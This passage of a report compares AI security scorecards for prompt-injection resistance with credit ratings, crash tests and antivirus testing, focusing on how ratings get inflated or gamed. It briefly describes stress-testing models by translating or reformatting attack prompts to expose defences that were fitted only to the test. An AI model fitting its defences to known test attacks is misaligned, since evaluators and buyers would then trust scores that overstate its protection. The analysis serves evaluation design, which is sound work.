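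The average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, equivalent to moving one bond in five up a whole category. This increase saved a typical issuer about 0.1 percentage points of interest, or $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better grade, as we would expect from a conflict of interest.

Higher ratings can still be more accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same period and found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better at predicting defaults relative to agencies paid by investors. One possible reason is that agencies use an issuer's private information only if the issuer is paying. An AI developer that paid for a test might likewise give the tester records of past attacks or a version of the model without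 filters, so payment can improve the evidence as well as inflate the grade.

### When it pays to inflate a rating

Agencies have long argued that they can't afford to inflate ratings, because investors would stop trusting them. Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, built a model of when that fear is strong enough. An issuer sees its proposed rating first and pays only if it wants the agency to publish it. So an agency that concludes a bond is bad, and says so, earns nothing. In simplified form, it gains by giving a good rating anyway if:

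fee > a × d × R

Suppose an agency's analysis has a 90% chance of being right (a), a bad bond has a 20% chance of defaulting (d), and the agency would lose $5 million in business if a bond it had praised defaulted (R). The expected loss from inflating a bad bond's rating is a × d × R, or $900,000, so doing it for a $500,000 fee isn't worth the risk. If an economic boom cuts d to 10%, the expected loss falls to $450,000, and inflating the rating becomes profitable.

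Booms also bring in more investors who take ratings at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest pension fund managers as an example, since their pay may depend little on how the bonds perform. Issuers can charge these investors more for a highly rated bond, so they can afford to pay the rating agency a higher fee. More accurate analysis doesn't clearly help, because it makes a false rating more likely to be exposed but also makes a good rating more valuable to sell.

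A second agency gives investors more information, but it also gives issuers another chance at a good rating. In the model, investors and issuers together often do better with one agency than with two.

Ratings can be too high even if every agency is honest. Skreta and Veldkamp explain in an article for CEPR, a network of economists, that an issuer who publishes only its highest rating gives investors a biased picture, just as a developer does by reporting only the best of several test results. In their theory, whether an issuer does this depends on whether its ratings agree. Investors pay more when they feel more certain, so an issuer gains by publishing two ratings that match.

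Suppose a second rating provides reassurance worth one point on a 100-point scale, and investors otherwise go by the average of the ratings they see:

| Two ratings | Value of publishing both | Value of publishing only the higher | Better for the issuer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 and 81 | 80.5 + 1 = 81.5 | 81 | Both |
| 70 and 90 | 80 + 1 = 81 | 90 | Only the higher |

Agencies tend to agree about simple bonds and disagree about complex ones, so rating shopping should become common as products get more complicated. Issuers also have a reason to complicate their products. Rating shopping fails if investors realise that a missing rating was probably a bad one.

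### What a third agency did

Moody's and S&P dominated corporate ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of ratings grew from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but the growth varied by industry. Becker and Milbourn used these differences to study how competition affected Moody's and S&P.

Where Fitch had a larger share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and their ratings matched bond prices less closely. S&P's ratings also predicted defaults less accurately. Companies that S&P rated speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated investment grade where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high.

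Rating shopping probably doesn't explain this, because Moody's and S&P rate almost every US corporate bond whether or not the issuer pays. Becker and Milbourn think competition reduced the agencies' expected profits, leaving them with less to lose from a damaged reputation. However, Fitch didn't expand at random, so something else could have caused both its growth and the higher ratings. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2015) re-examined the link for that reason. Competition doesn't always lower quality. Becker and Milbourn cite a study in which ratings of insurance companies became more informative when a second agency entered the market.

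### The mortgage ratings

The worst failures involved complex securities. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) pools loans or bonds and divides the income into layers. The top layer is the safest because its investors are paid first, and the rating agency decides how large a layer can be rated AAA.

*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) studied 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency had often approved larger AAA layers than its own main model supported. According to an earlier version of the study (Griffin and Tang, 2009), the agency adjusted the model's result upwards in 84% of cases, and the AAA layer was on average 12.1 percentage points larger than the model implied. The largest adjustments went to the CDOs that did worst in the model. For the bottom fifth, the model supported an AAA layer of 42.6% of the pool, and the agency approved 69.4%.

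The most likely justifications for overruling the model, such as an experienced manager or extra insurance, didn't explain the pattern, though analysts may sometimes have had good reasons. CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang estimated that the AAA layers would have received an average grade of BBB if the agency had followed its model and its own default standards.

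The banks that assembled CDOs could use the agencies' software for free, so they often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. An AI developer that could run a certifier's tests itself would have the same advantage.

*Rating Shopping or Catering?* found that CDO layers rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than layers that only one of them rated. So issuers weren't simply picking the more generous agency. If they had been, the layers with only one AAA rating should have been riskier, since the other agency had presumably been less impressed. Agencies also adjusted their results upwards when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient. They were apparently matching each other to win business, so a second AAA rating offered much less reassurance than it seemed to.

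The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US government set up to investigate the 2008 crisis, called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". HuffPost's *FCIC Testimony* includes figures for Moody's from the commission's chairman. In 2006, Moody's gave AAA ratings to 9,029 mortgage securities, more than 30 every working day. They were worth $869 billion, and 83% later lost that rating.

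The 83% figure counts downgrades, not defaults, and it doesn't measure how much of the failure was due to fees. Agencies might have missed the housing crash even if investors had paid them. The Commission blamed flawed computer models and too few staff as well as pressure from the firms that paid for ratings. But the agencies did have a lot of money at stake. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products.

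### When rules require a good rating

Investors have a reason to resist inflated ratings, because they lose money when a bond defaults. Regulation weakened that reason by rewarding investors for holding highly rated bonds.

In 1975, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began basing the amount of capital brokers must hold to cover losses partly on ratings from "nationally recognized" agencies. *Sowing the Seeds of a Future Crisis* shows that some SEC officials wanted to use market prices instead. They had reason to distrust ratings, since a division of Moody's had rated Penn Central's short-term debt "prime" until three weeks before the company went bankrupt.

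The change attracted little attention. Only 13 of the 151 letters the SEC received in its first consultation mentioned the rating agencies. Two years later, an SEC report criticised Moody's and S&P for their high ratings of New York City's debt before the city's financial crisis, but it didn't propose reviewing the rule. The idea spread to many other regulations, including ones for insurers and universities.

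Later rules made the reward for a high rating very large. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, describes a rule that required banks to hold capital equal to 4% of the value of ordinary mortgages but only 1.6% of the value of mortgage securities rated AA or better. A bank with $4 million of capital could therefore hold $100 million of mortgages or $250 million of highly rated securities. The bank might prefer a generous AA to an accurate BBB, even if it had doubts about the security. Making the buyer pay for the rating wouldn't solve this problem, because the buyer wants a high rating too.

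*Did Government Regulations Lead to Inflated Credit Ratings?* compared companies rated before the 1975 rule with companies given the same grade after it. Those first rated Baa, Moody's lowest investment grade, were 19% more likely to fall to speculative grade if they got the rating after the rule. The paper attributes this to the rule giving the recognised agencies more market power. However, the agencies had begun charging issuers only a few years earlier, so a before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the effects of the two changes. The study by Jiang and colleagues separates them better, because the 1975 rule applied to both of the agencies they compared.

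### Reforms, and ratings that investors buy

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, and the three agencies agreed that issuers would pay upfront, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, upfront payment removes an agency's reason to inflate ratings, but issuers can still hide bad ones. Bolton and colleagues would therefore also require agencies to disclose every rating an issuer orders. They recommend that someone oversee the agencies' methods too, because an agency with a guaranteed fee might do careless work.

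In 2006, Congress required the SEC to publish its criteria for recognising rating agencies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 created an SEC office to supervise the agencies and told federal regulators to remove references to ratings from their rules. But issuers continued to pay for their own ratings. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Act had done little about this conflict of interest, and that a Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings.

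Some of the most encouraging evidence comes from Egan-Jones, a small agency that charges investors. Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of 588 companies before and after Egan-Jones began rating them too. S&P's ratings became three times as responsive to changes in the companies' credit risk, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the study (2014). Egan-Jones might have chosen companies whose S&P ratings were about to become more responsive anyway, but S&P seemed to respond only when Egan-Jones's rating was lower than its own. That suggests S&P was worried about looking too generous.

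Egan-Jones's investor-paid ratings aren't clearly better. Qin and Zhou's *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (2025) found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was less strict and no more accurate. S&P and Fitch both charge issuers, so who pays doesn't determine quality by itself. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes evidence that investor-paid ratings can also be biased towards clients' existing investments, though less so when a company's investors are sophisticated. Similarly, a company that has already built its product on an AI model would prefer that model to score well.

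Egan-Jones could publicly contradict S&P's ratings without needing the issuer's money or permission, and this seems to have improved S&P's ratings. Fitch also competed with S&P, but it depended on the same issuers.

### How well the comparison fits AI

| Condition for inflated ratings | Bond ratings | AI security scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| The rated company pays | Usually | Not usually, as far as publishers disclose |
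| It can hide a bad result | Often for complex securities, rarely for corporate bonds | Not for released models, but yes for private tests |
| Raters disagree | Mostly about complex securities | Often, except about the best and worst models |
| Failures expose bad ratings | Slowly, through defaults | Rarely, because nobody keeps a consistent count of incidents |
| Rules reward a high rating | Yes | The EU's AI Act calls for tests against attack, but not for a particular score |

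A scorecard publisher can test a released AI model without the developer's permission, just as Moody's and S&P can rate a company's bonds from its public accounts. An issuer of mortgage securities, however, could prevent a rating by withholding information. A developer that offers a model only to selected customers has similar control, because it decides who can test the model.

Scorecards disagree enough that developers could benefit from shopping for a favorable score. For now, though, they can only choose which scores to quote, and can't remove a bad one from F5's or Cisco's website. Buyers who know where to find the other scores can therefore correct most of the bias from selective quoting.

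A scorecard publisher's reputation is at less risk than a rating agency's was. A bond default is public and anyone can look up the bond's rating, but a successful prompt injection may go unnoticed. Even if it comes to light, the publisher can blame the customer's settings or tools. In Bolton and colleagues' formula, d would be the chance that a failure discredits the score. If that chance were 1% instead of 20%, the expected loss in the example would fall from $900,000 to $45,000, so even a small fee could be tempting.

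### What would make the old conflict apply

Paid certification would make AI testing much more like bond rating, especially if developers could choose the certifier and keep failed attempts secret. The certifier would also have few possible clients. In a sample of deals that the SEC examined, 12 firms arranged 80% of the subprime mortgage securities, which made each firm a valuable customer for the rating agencies. The Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine AI developers. A certifier that earned equal fees from all nine would lose 11% of its income if one left.

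Procurement rules could do similar damage without any payment to the publisher. Suppose a government department bought only models that Cisco rates Excellent, which requires a score of at least 85. A developer whose model scored 84 would gain a great deal from one more point, even though the margin of error can be about two points. If the department already preferred one model, it would also want that model to pass.

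Insurers could create the same incentive by offering a discount to companies that use highly rated models. If the discount were $50,000 a year and the insurer paid for most failures, a customer would have little reason to question a generous score. The insurer could check whether highly rated models led to fewer claims, and because it would bear the losses, it would have more reason to do so than the banks' regulators, who lost no money of their own when a rating was wrong.

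Two 2026 proposals, an audit plan by Brundage and colleagues and an accreditation body proposed by the Federation of American Scientists, would move AI towards formal certification. Neither would make a security score a condition of sale. There is probably commercial demand for certificates too, since a start-up might pay for a document that answered its customers' security questionnaires.

If developers start paying for certificates, the free scorecards could become more useful as a check on those certificates. F5 and Cisco sell protection, so they have little reason to support an inflated grade. Their low scores could put pressure on a paid certifier, much as Egan-Jones's low ratings did on S&P, if buyers compared the scores with the certificates and F5 and Cisco could show that their low scores were right.

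## What do crash tests show about scores that work?

Drivers of cars that do well in crash tests are less likely to die in real crashes than drivers of cars that do badly. Researchers in several countries have found this link after allowing for the cars' weight and the way people drive them. Nobody has yet found a similar link between AI security scores and real incidents. But crash ratings have misled buyers, most clearly when some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the testers hit.

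### Who runs the tests

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal road-safety agency, runs the oldest of the three main programmes. It has crash-tested new cars and published the results since model year 1979. It began giving star ratings in model year 1994, according to its *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program* (2008). NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program NCAP Safety Labeling* (2011) says the ratings are meant to inform buyers and give carmakers a reason to exceed the legal minimum.

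The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit funded entirely by car insurers, began rating vehicles in 1995 to fill gaps in the government's tests. It rates them good, acceptable, marginal or poor. IIHS (2025) gives the full history.

Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, has tested cars since 1997. Bäumer, Hautzinger and Pfeiffer, in *Method Development Study on Generating a Safety Performance Indicator*, list its backers as transport ministries, motoring clubs, insurers and research institutes. Carmakers are not members of the consortium, but they provide the cars, and each rating uses up about seven.

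### From a dummy's chest to a row of stars

In the original US test, a car hits a barrier at 35 mph with belted dummies in the front seats. The dummies measure the impact on the head, the acceleration of the chest and the force on each thigh bone (Kahane, 1994, *Correlation of NCAP Performance with Fatality Risk in Actual Head-On Collisions*). Federal law sets limits for all three in a similar test at 30 mph. The energy of a crash rises with the square of the speed, so the 35 mph test involves 36% more energy than the 30 mph test.

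Injury researchers have estimated how likely a given impact is to hurt a person. One formula that the agency has used for severe chest injuries, where x is the chest's acceleration in g (multiples of the force of gravity), is:

chance of injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(4.3425 − 0.063x))

In Kahane's data, cars from model years 1979 to 1982 averaged 54.9 g, which gives a 29% chance. Cars from model years 1987 to 1991 averaged 46.5 g, which gives a 20% chance.

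The agency can then combine the risks to different parts of the body. If a crash had a 10% chance of causing a severe head injury and a 20% chance of causing a severe chest injury, and the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28%

A lower risk earns more stars. Under the rules NHTSA adopted in 2008, the stars depend on relative risk (NHTSA, 2014). The overall rating now also includes two side-impact tests and an assessment of how easily the vehicle rolls over.

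A crash-test star rating starts from an estimate of injury to a person. An AI model's attack success rate measures harm less directly, because a successful attack could produce anything from a swear word to help with a weapon.

### Why death rates alone mislead

Death counts for each model of car are a poor check on its rating because drivers differ too much between models. Kahane cites figures for 1985–87 models that range from 60 deaths per million registered vehicle years in the Volvo 740 and 760 to 520 in the Chevrolet Corvette. The Corvette attracted people who drove faster, so it was probably not nine times as dangerous to crash in as the Volvos.

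Adjusting for the drivers' age and sex and the size of the car doesn't solve the problem. The Chevrolet Nova was essentially the same car as the four-door Toyota Corolla, yet after these adjustments the Nova had 95% of its predicted deaths and the Corolla only 70%, presumably because the two brands attracted different drivers.

Kahane studied head-on collisions between two cars because both drivers are in the same crash, so it hardly matters which of them was drunk or speeding. The drivers' age and sex still matter, and so does the cars' weight, because the lighter car changes speed more abruptly. Kahane used formulas that account for these differences to calculate how many deaths to expect if the cars were otherwise equally safe. The formulas predict 10.8 times as many deaths among 50-year-old women in 2,500-pound cars as among the 20-year-old men in 3,000-pound cars who collide with them.

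### What the head-on crashes showed

Kahane found 396 fatal head-on collisions in which both drivers wore seat belts and the agency had tested both cars or near-identical ones. In 125 of them, one car had recorded more than 56 g to the dummy's chest and the other had recorded less. The drivers of the high-g cars suffered 80 deaths, against 68.2 expected. The drivers of the low-g cars suffered 74, against 77.6 expected. The reduction in risk for the better cars was:

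1 − (74 ÷ 80) ÷ (77.6 ÷ 68.2) = 19%

A score combining all the measurements did better, with a 26% reduction, but Kahane had chosen its weights to fit these same crashes. On a slightly different set of crashes, it was only a little better than a simple sum. Leg injuries rarely kill, but even the force on the thighs predicted deaths, probably because it reflected how well the whole car was designed.

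Cars also became safer as their test results improved. Between the 1979–82 and 1987–91 model years, the share of cars with poor combined scores fell from 49% to 9%, and belted drivers' risk of death in head-on crashes fell by 24%. Kahane doesn't attribute all of the improvement to the programme, because the government had also begun to require automatic protection such as airbags.

Lie and Tingvall (2002), in *How Do Euro NCAP Results Correlate with Real-Life Injury Risks*, applied a similar method to Swedish police reports of crashes between two cars. For each star level, they compared injuries to drivers of the rated cars with injuries to the drivers they collided with:

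relative risk = (both injured + only the rated car's driver) ÷ (both injured + only the other driver)

For severe and fatal injuries in three-star cars, this was (68 + 59) ÷ (68 + 140), or 0.61. But three-star cars weighed 1,450 kg on average and two-star cars only 1,260 kg. Lie and Tingvall estimated that each 100 kg changed a driver's risk by 7%, and used this to remove the effect of weight:

| Euro NCAP stars | Relative risk before correction | With the effect of weight removed |
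|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The three-star cars' advantage over two-star cars falls from 34% to 16%. The study's main finding, that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer, therefore seems to overstate the effect of design alone. A heavier car does protect its buyer better, but it puts the people it hits at greater risk. The study found no clear link between ratings and minor injuries, a category that includes neck injuries with lasting effects.

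Later Swedish studies by Kullgren and colleagues covered more crashes and included five-star cars. Bäumer and colleagues report that in the 2010 study, drivers of five-star cars had a 23% lower risk of serious or fatal injury than drivers of two-star cars, and a 68% lower risk of death. The 2019 study, which covered 102,466 crashes, found a 40% lower risk of death. The larger study probably gives the better estimate, because deaths are rare and estimates based on only a few of them vary a lot.

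The difference was even bigger for IIHS's ratings, but the first reports overstated it. *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (Farmer, 2005) found that when similar vehicles collided head-on, the odds of death were 74% lower for drivers of vehicles rated good than for drivers of those rated poor. The confidence limits were wide, at 28% and 91%. IIHS's *Test performance predicts outcomes in real-world crashes* (2004) had described this result as drivers being "about 74 percent less likely to die", but a 74% reduction in the odds of death is a smaller reduction in the probability of death.

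If 70% of the drivers in the vehicles rated poor died, their odds of death would be 70 to 30, or 2.33. Odds 74% lower would be 0.61, which means a 38% chance of dying, only 46% lower than 70%. IIHS now gives 46% for this test, perhaps because someone made the same correction.

### Side impacts

Side crashes are harder to survive because so little of the car separates the occupant from whatever hits it. In the side test that IIHS ran from 2003 to 2022, a 1,500 kg barrier shaped like the front of an SUV or pickup hit the driver's side at 50 km/h. Teoh and Lund, in *IIHS Side Crash Test Ratings and Occupant Death Risk in Real-World Crashes*, compared the results with ten years of US crash records. In left-side crashes, the death rate was 92 per 100,000 drivers in vehicles rated good and 347 per 100,000 in vehicles rated poor.

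That is a difference of 73%, and adjusting for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight reduced it to 70%. Every vehicle in the study had side airbags as standard, so the rating reflected more than whether a car had them. Of the rating's components, the strength of the vehicle's structure was most closely linked to survival.

A newer test shows a much smaller benefit. In the small-overlap test, which IIHS introduced in 2012, only the front corner of the car hits the barrier, as when a car clips a tree. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of those rated poor.

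However, US crash records don't identify small-overlap crashes, so the study had to count all frontal crashes. In an earlier IIHS study, small-overlap crashes made up about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured drivers of well-rated vehicles. If they cause a quarter of the deaths and a good rating halves those deaths, total deaths fall by 12.5%, close to what Teoh and Monfort found. A study of AI incidents would have the same problem if its records didn't separate prompt injections from other failures.

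Much of this evidence comes from the organisations that run the tests, which have a reason to find that their ratings work. But Congress ordered the study behind Kahane's report, and its audit office, GAO, also checked the government's tests. GAO's *Highway Safety* found a significant link between the injuries the tests predicted and real death rates. GAO also doubted that repeated tests would give consistent results, and pointed out that a frontal test can't predict protection in other kinds of crash.

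### The unprotected passenger

IIHS at first ran its small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver. Carmakers responded quickly, and 13 of them had changed the structure of 97 vehicles by 2016. Nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) describes the same test run on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side. Only the Hyundai Tucson would have earned a good rating. Three would have been rated acceptable, two marginal, and the Toyota RAV4 poor. The barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the RAV4's cabin than it had on the driver's side, and the door came open. In the Nissan Rogue the difference was 10 inches, and the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off.

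A buyer could not have predicted that the passenger's side would be weaker. With the bumper covers off, the two sides of the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different, but the Subaru Forester and Mazda CX-5 were also weaker on the passenger's side even though they looked symmetrical. Carmakers can strengthen one side without making it look different, by changing the metal in a part or making it a few millimetres thicker.

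IIHS had encouraged carmakers to start with the driver's side if that meant they could improve more vehicles sooner, so they weren't simply cheating. But they had protected whichever sides somebody tested. When IIHS tried an older, easier test on the passenger's side of the RAV4 and the Honda CR-V, both did well. Countries that drive on the left also use that test, and there it hits the same side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test.

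IIHS warned in 2016 that it might start rating the passenger's side the next year, and it did. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that none of the first group of midsize cars had a poor or marginal structure. The earlier test was of SUVs, so the results don't measure the improvement exactly. IIHS also required an acceptable or good passenger-side rating for its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023) reports that by 2023 nearly every vehicle it tested was rated good on both sides.

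A publisher of AI scorecards could look for the same kind of gap by repeating its attacks in forms that developers don't expect, such as translating the prompts into Portuguese or putting them in a spreadsheet instead of a chat message. A model that resisted the original prompts but not the translated ones would have the same fault as the RAV4.

A rating also applies only to the version of the car that the testers crashed. Euro NCAP bases its stars on a model's standard equipment, and since 2016 it has been able to give a second rating to the same model with an optional safety package. A car sold under the same name in another country may have fewer airbags or a weaker body, so the European stars may not apply to it.

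### When nearly every car gets five stars

Successful ratings tend to become less useful to buyers, because so many products earn the top score that it no longer helps buyers choose between them. Between 2009 and 2019, 305 of the 437 models that Euro NCAP rated got five stars. IIHS gave its top side-impact rating, "good," to 17% of the vehicles it tested in 2003 and to all of them in 2010.

Top marks didn't eliminate the danger. Brumbelow, Mueller and Arbelaez (2015), in *Occurrence of serious injury in real-world side impacts*, note that 93% of 2012–14 models had good side ratings, yet side impacts still accounted for about a quarter of vehicle occupant deaths in 2012. Small differences between high scores may also mean little. Kahane found more deaths in cars with poor results, but no significant difference between cars with exceptionally good results and those with average ones. F5's August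 2026 table, where all ten models scored between 89 and 99, may have the same problem.

The testers' answer is to make the tests harder:

- **IIHS** replaced its side test with one that has a heavier barrier, a higher speed and 82% more energy. It also retired its original frontal test in 2024, after adding a dummy in the back seat to the new version.
- **Euro NCAP** added a full-width frontal crash in 2015. In 2020 it added a test of impacts on the side of the car farther from the occupant, and began to assess how easily rescuers can get people out.
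- **NHTSA** announced tougher star ratings in July 2008 for the 2010 model year, then postponed them until 2011, as NHTSA's *Consumer Information; New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2008) records.

Harder tests make it difficult to compare new ratings with old ones. Euro NCAP's average rating stayed between about 4.3 and 4.8 stars from 2009 to 2019. Bäumer and colleagues conclude that cars improved about as fast as the tests got harder, so the averages alone showed no progress. F5's monthly scores are difficult to compare for the same reason, but Euro NCAP dates its tests and publishes its rules, so researchers can convert old results to a newer standard. Bäumer and colleagues did this with help from experts at Germany's federal road research institute, and found that the country's cars had become steadily safer.

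### Why the scores work, and whether AI scorecards could

Insurers make good funders because they pay when people get hurt. If IIHS gave a dangerous car a good rating, its funders would face larger claims. Insurers would also gain little from making every product look unsafe, unlike the security vendors behind some AI scorecards.

Testers also need to know that they are crashing the same car that customers buy. The surest way is to buy it anonymously, but the programmes don't always do that. Euro NCAP accepts cars from carmakers, and IIHS accepts video and data from carmakers' own passenger-side tests, though it assigns the rating itself and runs occasional tests to check. Relying on carmakers in this way is less risky than relying on the developer of a closed AI model would be, because anyone with enough money can buy the same car and crash it.

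The table compares crash tests with AI scorecards on these and other conditions:

| Condition | Crash tests | AI security scorecards |
|---|---|---|
| The test measures something close to the harm | Yes: dummy readings give an estimated chance of injury | Partly: the attacks are real, but the harm from a success varies enormously |
| The tester controls what it tests | Mostly, with some cars and data from carmakers | Mostly: publishers pick released models, but developers run the closed ones |
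| The product stays the same after the test | Usually, until the carmaker redesigns it | Only for open-weight models |
| The funders gain from fewer injuries or incidents | Yes for insurers | Not clearly: several publishers sell protection or work with developers |
| Independent records show what happened later | Yes: national databases of crashes | No consistent count of incidents |
| The tests get harder, with notice | Yes, often years ahead | Some add new attacks, but readers can't always tell how much harder the test became |
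| The danger stays the same when defences improve | Yes | No: attackers change tactics |

AI publishers could meet most of these conditions with enough money and cooperation, but not the last. A tree doesn't look for the weak side of a car. Suppose a car meets ten kinds of crash equally often, and the driver has a 1% chance of dying in nine of them and a 10% chance in the tenth. The average risk is:

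(9 × 1% + 10%) ÷ 10 = 1.9%

Suppose an AI model faces ten kinds of attack with the same success rates. Against an attacker who picks at random, it also fails 1.9% of the time. But an attacker who finds the tenth kind will use only that one, and the model will then fail 10% of the time. If the developer fixes that weakness, the attacker will look for another.

This also changes how much a tester can safely publish. NHTSA publishes its test procedures and reports, and IIHS can announce a new crash test a year before it starts, because a car strengthened for the test will also do better against a real wall. If the publisher of an AI security scorecard announced its exact attacks a year ahead, developers could block them, and attackers would have a year to think of different ones.

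## What happened when the security industry rated security products and companies?

Ratings of security products and of companies' defences caused disputes long before AI scorecards existed. Vendors submitted versions of their products that would score well, went to court over bad results or dropped out of tests, and companies whose defences were rated complained that the methods were secret. Most reforms gave the rated companies more information and influence. This made ratings fairer to them, but there is less evidence that it helped buyers. Several of the companies involved, including Cisco, Microsoft and CrowdStrike, now publish or support AI scorecards.

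### Antivirus tests

In 2015, three testing laboratories, AV-Comparatives, AV-TEST and Virus Bulletin, withdrew that year's awards from the Chinese antivirus company Qihoo 360 (The Register, *CHEATER! Test labs out AV vendor for using rival's engine*, 2015). Qihoo's product contained four engines, the components that recognise malicious files. Graham Cluley's *Revealed* quotes the labs' finding that every copy Qihoo submitted for testing had an engine from another company, Bitdefender, turned on and Qihoo's own engine turned off. Customers in Qihoo's main markets got the product with Bitdefender's engine off and Qihoo's on, which the labs said gave considerably weaker protection.

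A tester who downloaded the product without telling Qihoo might not have noticed the difference, because Qihoo had also posted copies with the test settings on apparently public pages of its websites.

Qihoo denied giving the labs a different version and said it would leave their tests, according to South China Morning Post's *Qihoo cuts ties with three antivirus testing firms in software dispute*. Both sides may have been literally right, because the dispute was about which engines were on by default. The labs also revoked the rankings of Tencent, another Chinese company, according to CIO's *Tencent, Qihoo antimalware firms are accused of cheating*.

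One remedy was better labelling. In October 2017, AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360* page listed the product twice. It scored 1 out of 6 for protection and got no certificate with its default engine, but scored 4 and got a certificate with engines from Avira and Bitdefender switched on. The other marks were identical, so a buyer could see what the extra engines added.

The industry's broader reform came from the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), a nonprofit whose members include vendors and testers. A working group of twenty vendors and testers wrote a testing standard, which AMTSO (2018) adopted on 22 May 2018. As SearchSecurity explained, the standard requires testers to notify AMTSO and publish a test plan in advance, so that vendors can point out problems. Testers can still choose their own methods.

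But a vendor can also use the plan to prepare for the test. Vendors had a lot of influence over the standard too. In a court filing, *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2019), the U.S. Department of Justice noted AMTSO's admission that vendors outnumbered testers among its members. It warned that requiring a large majority doesn't protect a minority if one group has most of the votes. If 40 of 50 members were vendors and a standard needed 70% of the vote, the vendors could pass it without any tester's support.

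Unlike some other vendors, the antivirus company ESET voted against the standard. A lawyer for NSS Labs, a testing company that also opposed the standard, argued that ESET had wanted even tighter restrictions on testers, but NSS had not made that allegation in its complaint.

AMTSO says numerous independent labs have since adopted the standard and many use it routinely. This suggests that testers can work with it, but not that their scores now better predict how well a product protects its users. Advance notice doesn't stop a vendor from doing what Qihoo did, so testers still have to check the settings themselves.

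### CrowdStrike's lawsuit against NSS Labs

NSS Labs sold private tests to vendors and published comparisons of competing products. In 2016 the security company CrowdStrike hired NSS to test Falcon, a product that protects laptops and other devices, and disputed the quality of the results. NSS then ran a public test without CrowdStrike's cooperation, using a copy of Falcon it got through a third party. CrowdStrike's standard terms barred customers from letting others use the software and prohibited "any competitive analysis" of it.

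CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017, four days before NSS was due to present the results at the RSA Conference. The U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, in *CrowdStrike, Inc. v. NSS Labs, Inc* (2017), refused to stop publication. It reasoned that CrowdStrike could respond publicly to a bad test, whereas a delay could make the results worthless because security products change quickly. It also reasoned that letting any vendor block a report by questioning its methods would endanger NSS's business.

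The report came out on schedule. It ranked Falcon 12th of 13 products and gave it a "caution" rating, NSS's lowest, according to Orange County Business Journal's *CrowdStrike's Effort to Block Industry Report Fails*. A comparison of all the products cost $2,500.

In May 2019, NSS retracted its Falcon result and apologised as part of a confidential settlement of a lawsuit. Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019) quotes NSS's admission that the test was incomplete and that Falcon "was not properly configured with prevention capabilities enabled". Because of the settlement, NSS may not have chosen those words freely. If they are accurate, NSS tested Falcon with settings that were too weak, which is the opposite of the mistake Qihoo had tried to cause by giving testers stronger settings than its customers had.

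The judge had expected a public argument to expose any errors. CrowdStrike objected publicly at once, but buyers had no easy way to tell whether it was right or just unhappy with its result. The retraction came 27 months after publication, when few people would still have been using the 2017 report to choose a product.

### NSS Labs' own lawsuit, closure and return

In September 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, ESET, the antivirus company Symantec and AMTSO, accusing them of conspiring to boycott testers who refused to follow AMTSO's new standard. A Symantec employee had told AMTSO's members that his company would deal only with testers who followed the standard.

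The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2019), in *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss with Leave to Amend*, dismissed NSS's case because NSS had not alleged enough facts to support it, but let NSS amend its complaint. The standard was voluntary, and NSS was still testing products without following it. NSS also hadn't shown what share of the market Symantec and ESET had, so the court couldn't tell how much a boycott by them would hurt.

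NSS filed a new complaint but dropped it on 3 December. NSS Labs (2019) said that AMTSO had become fairer and more balanced, and that vendors were working better with testers. Symantec's law firm, Wilson Sonsini (2019), pointed out that NSS dropped the case the day before its response to the vendors' latest motion was due. A new owner had also taken over NSS in October and may not have wanted to pay for the case.

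A year later, NSS closed, blaming the pandemic. But former employees said its money troubles had started earlier, according to SearchSecurity's *NSS Labs ceases operations amid financial turmoil* (2020). NSS's former chief executive, Vikram Phatak, blamed "internal strife" at the private equity firm that owned the company.

Phatak bought some of NSS Labs' assets and relaunched the company in July 2025 under the ownership of its senior staff. NSS Labs (2025) said it would sell confidential tests to vendors, service providers and companies that buy security products. It also runs tests for CyberRatings.org, a nonprofit that publishes the results.

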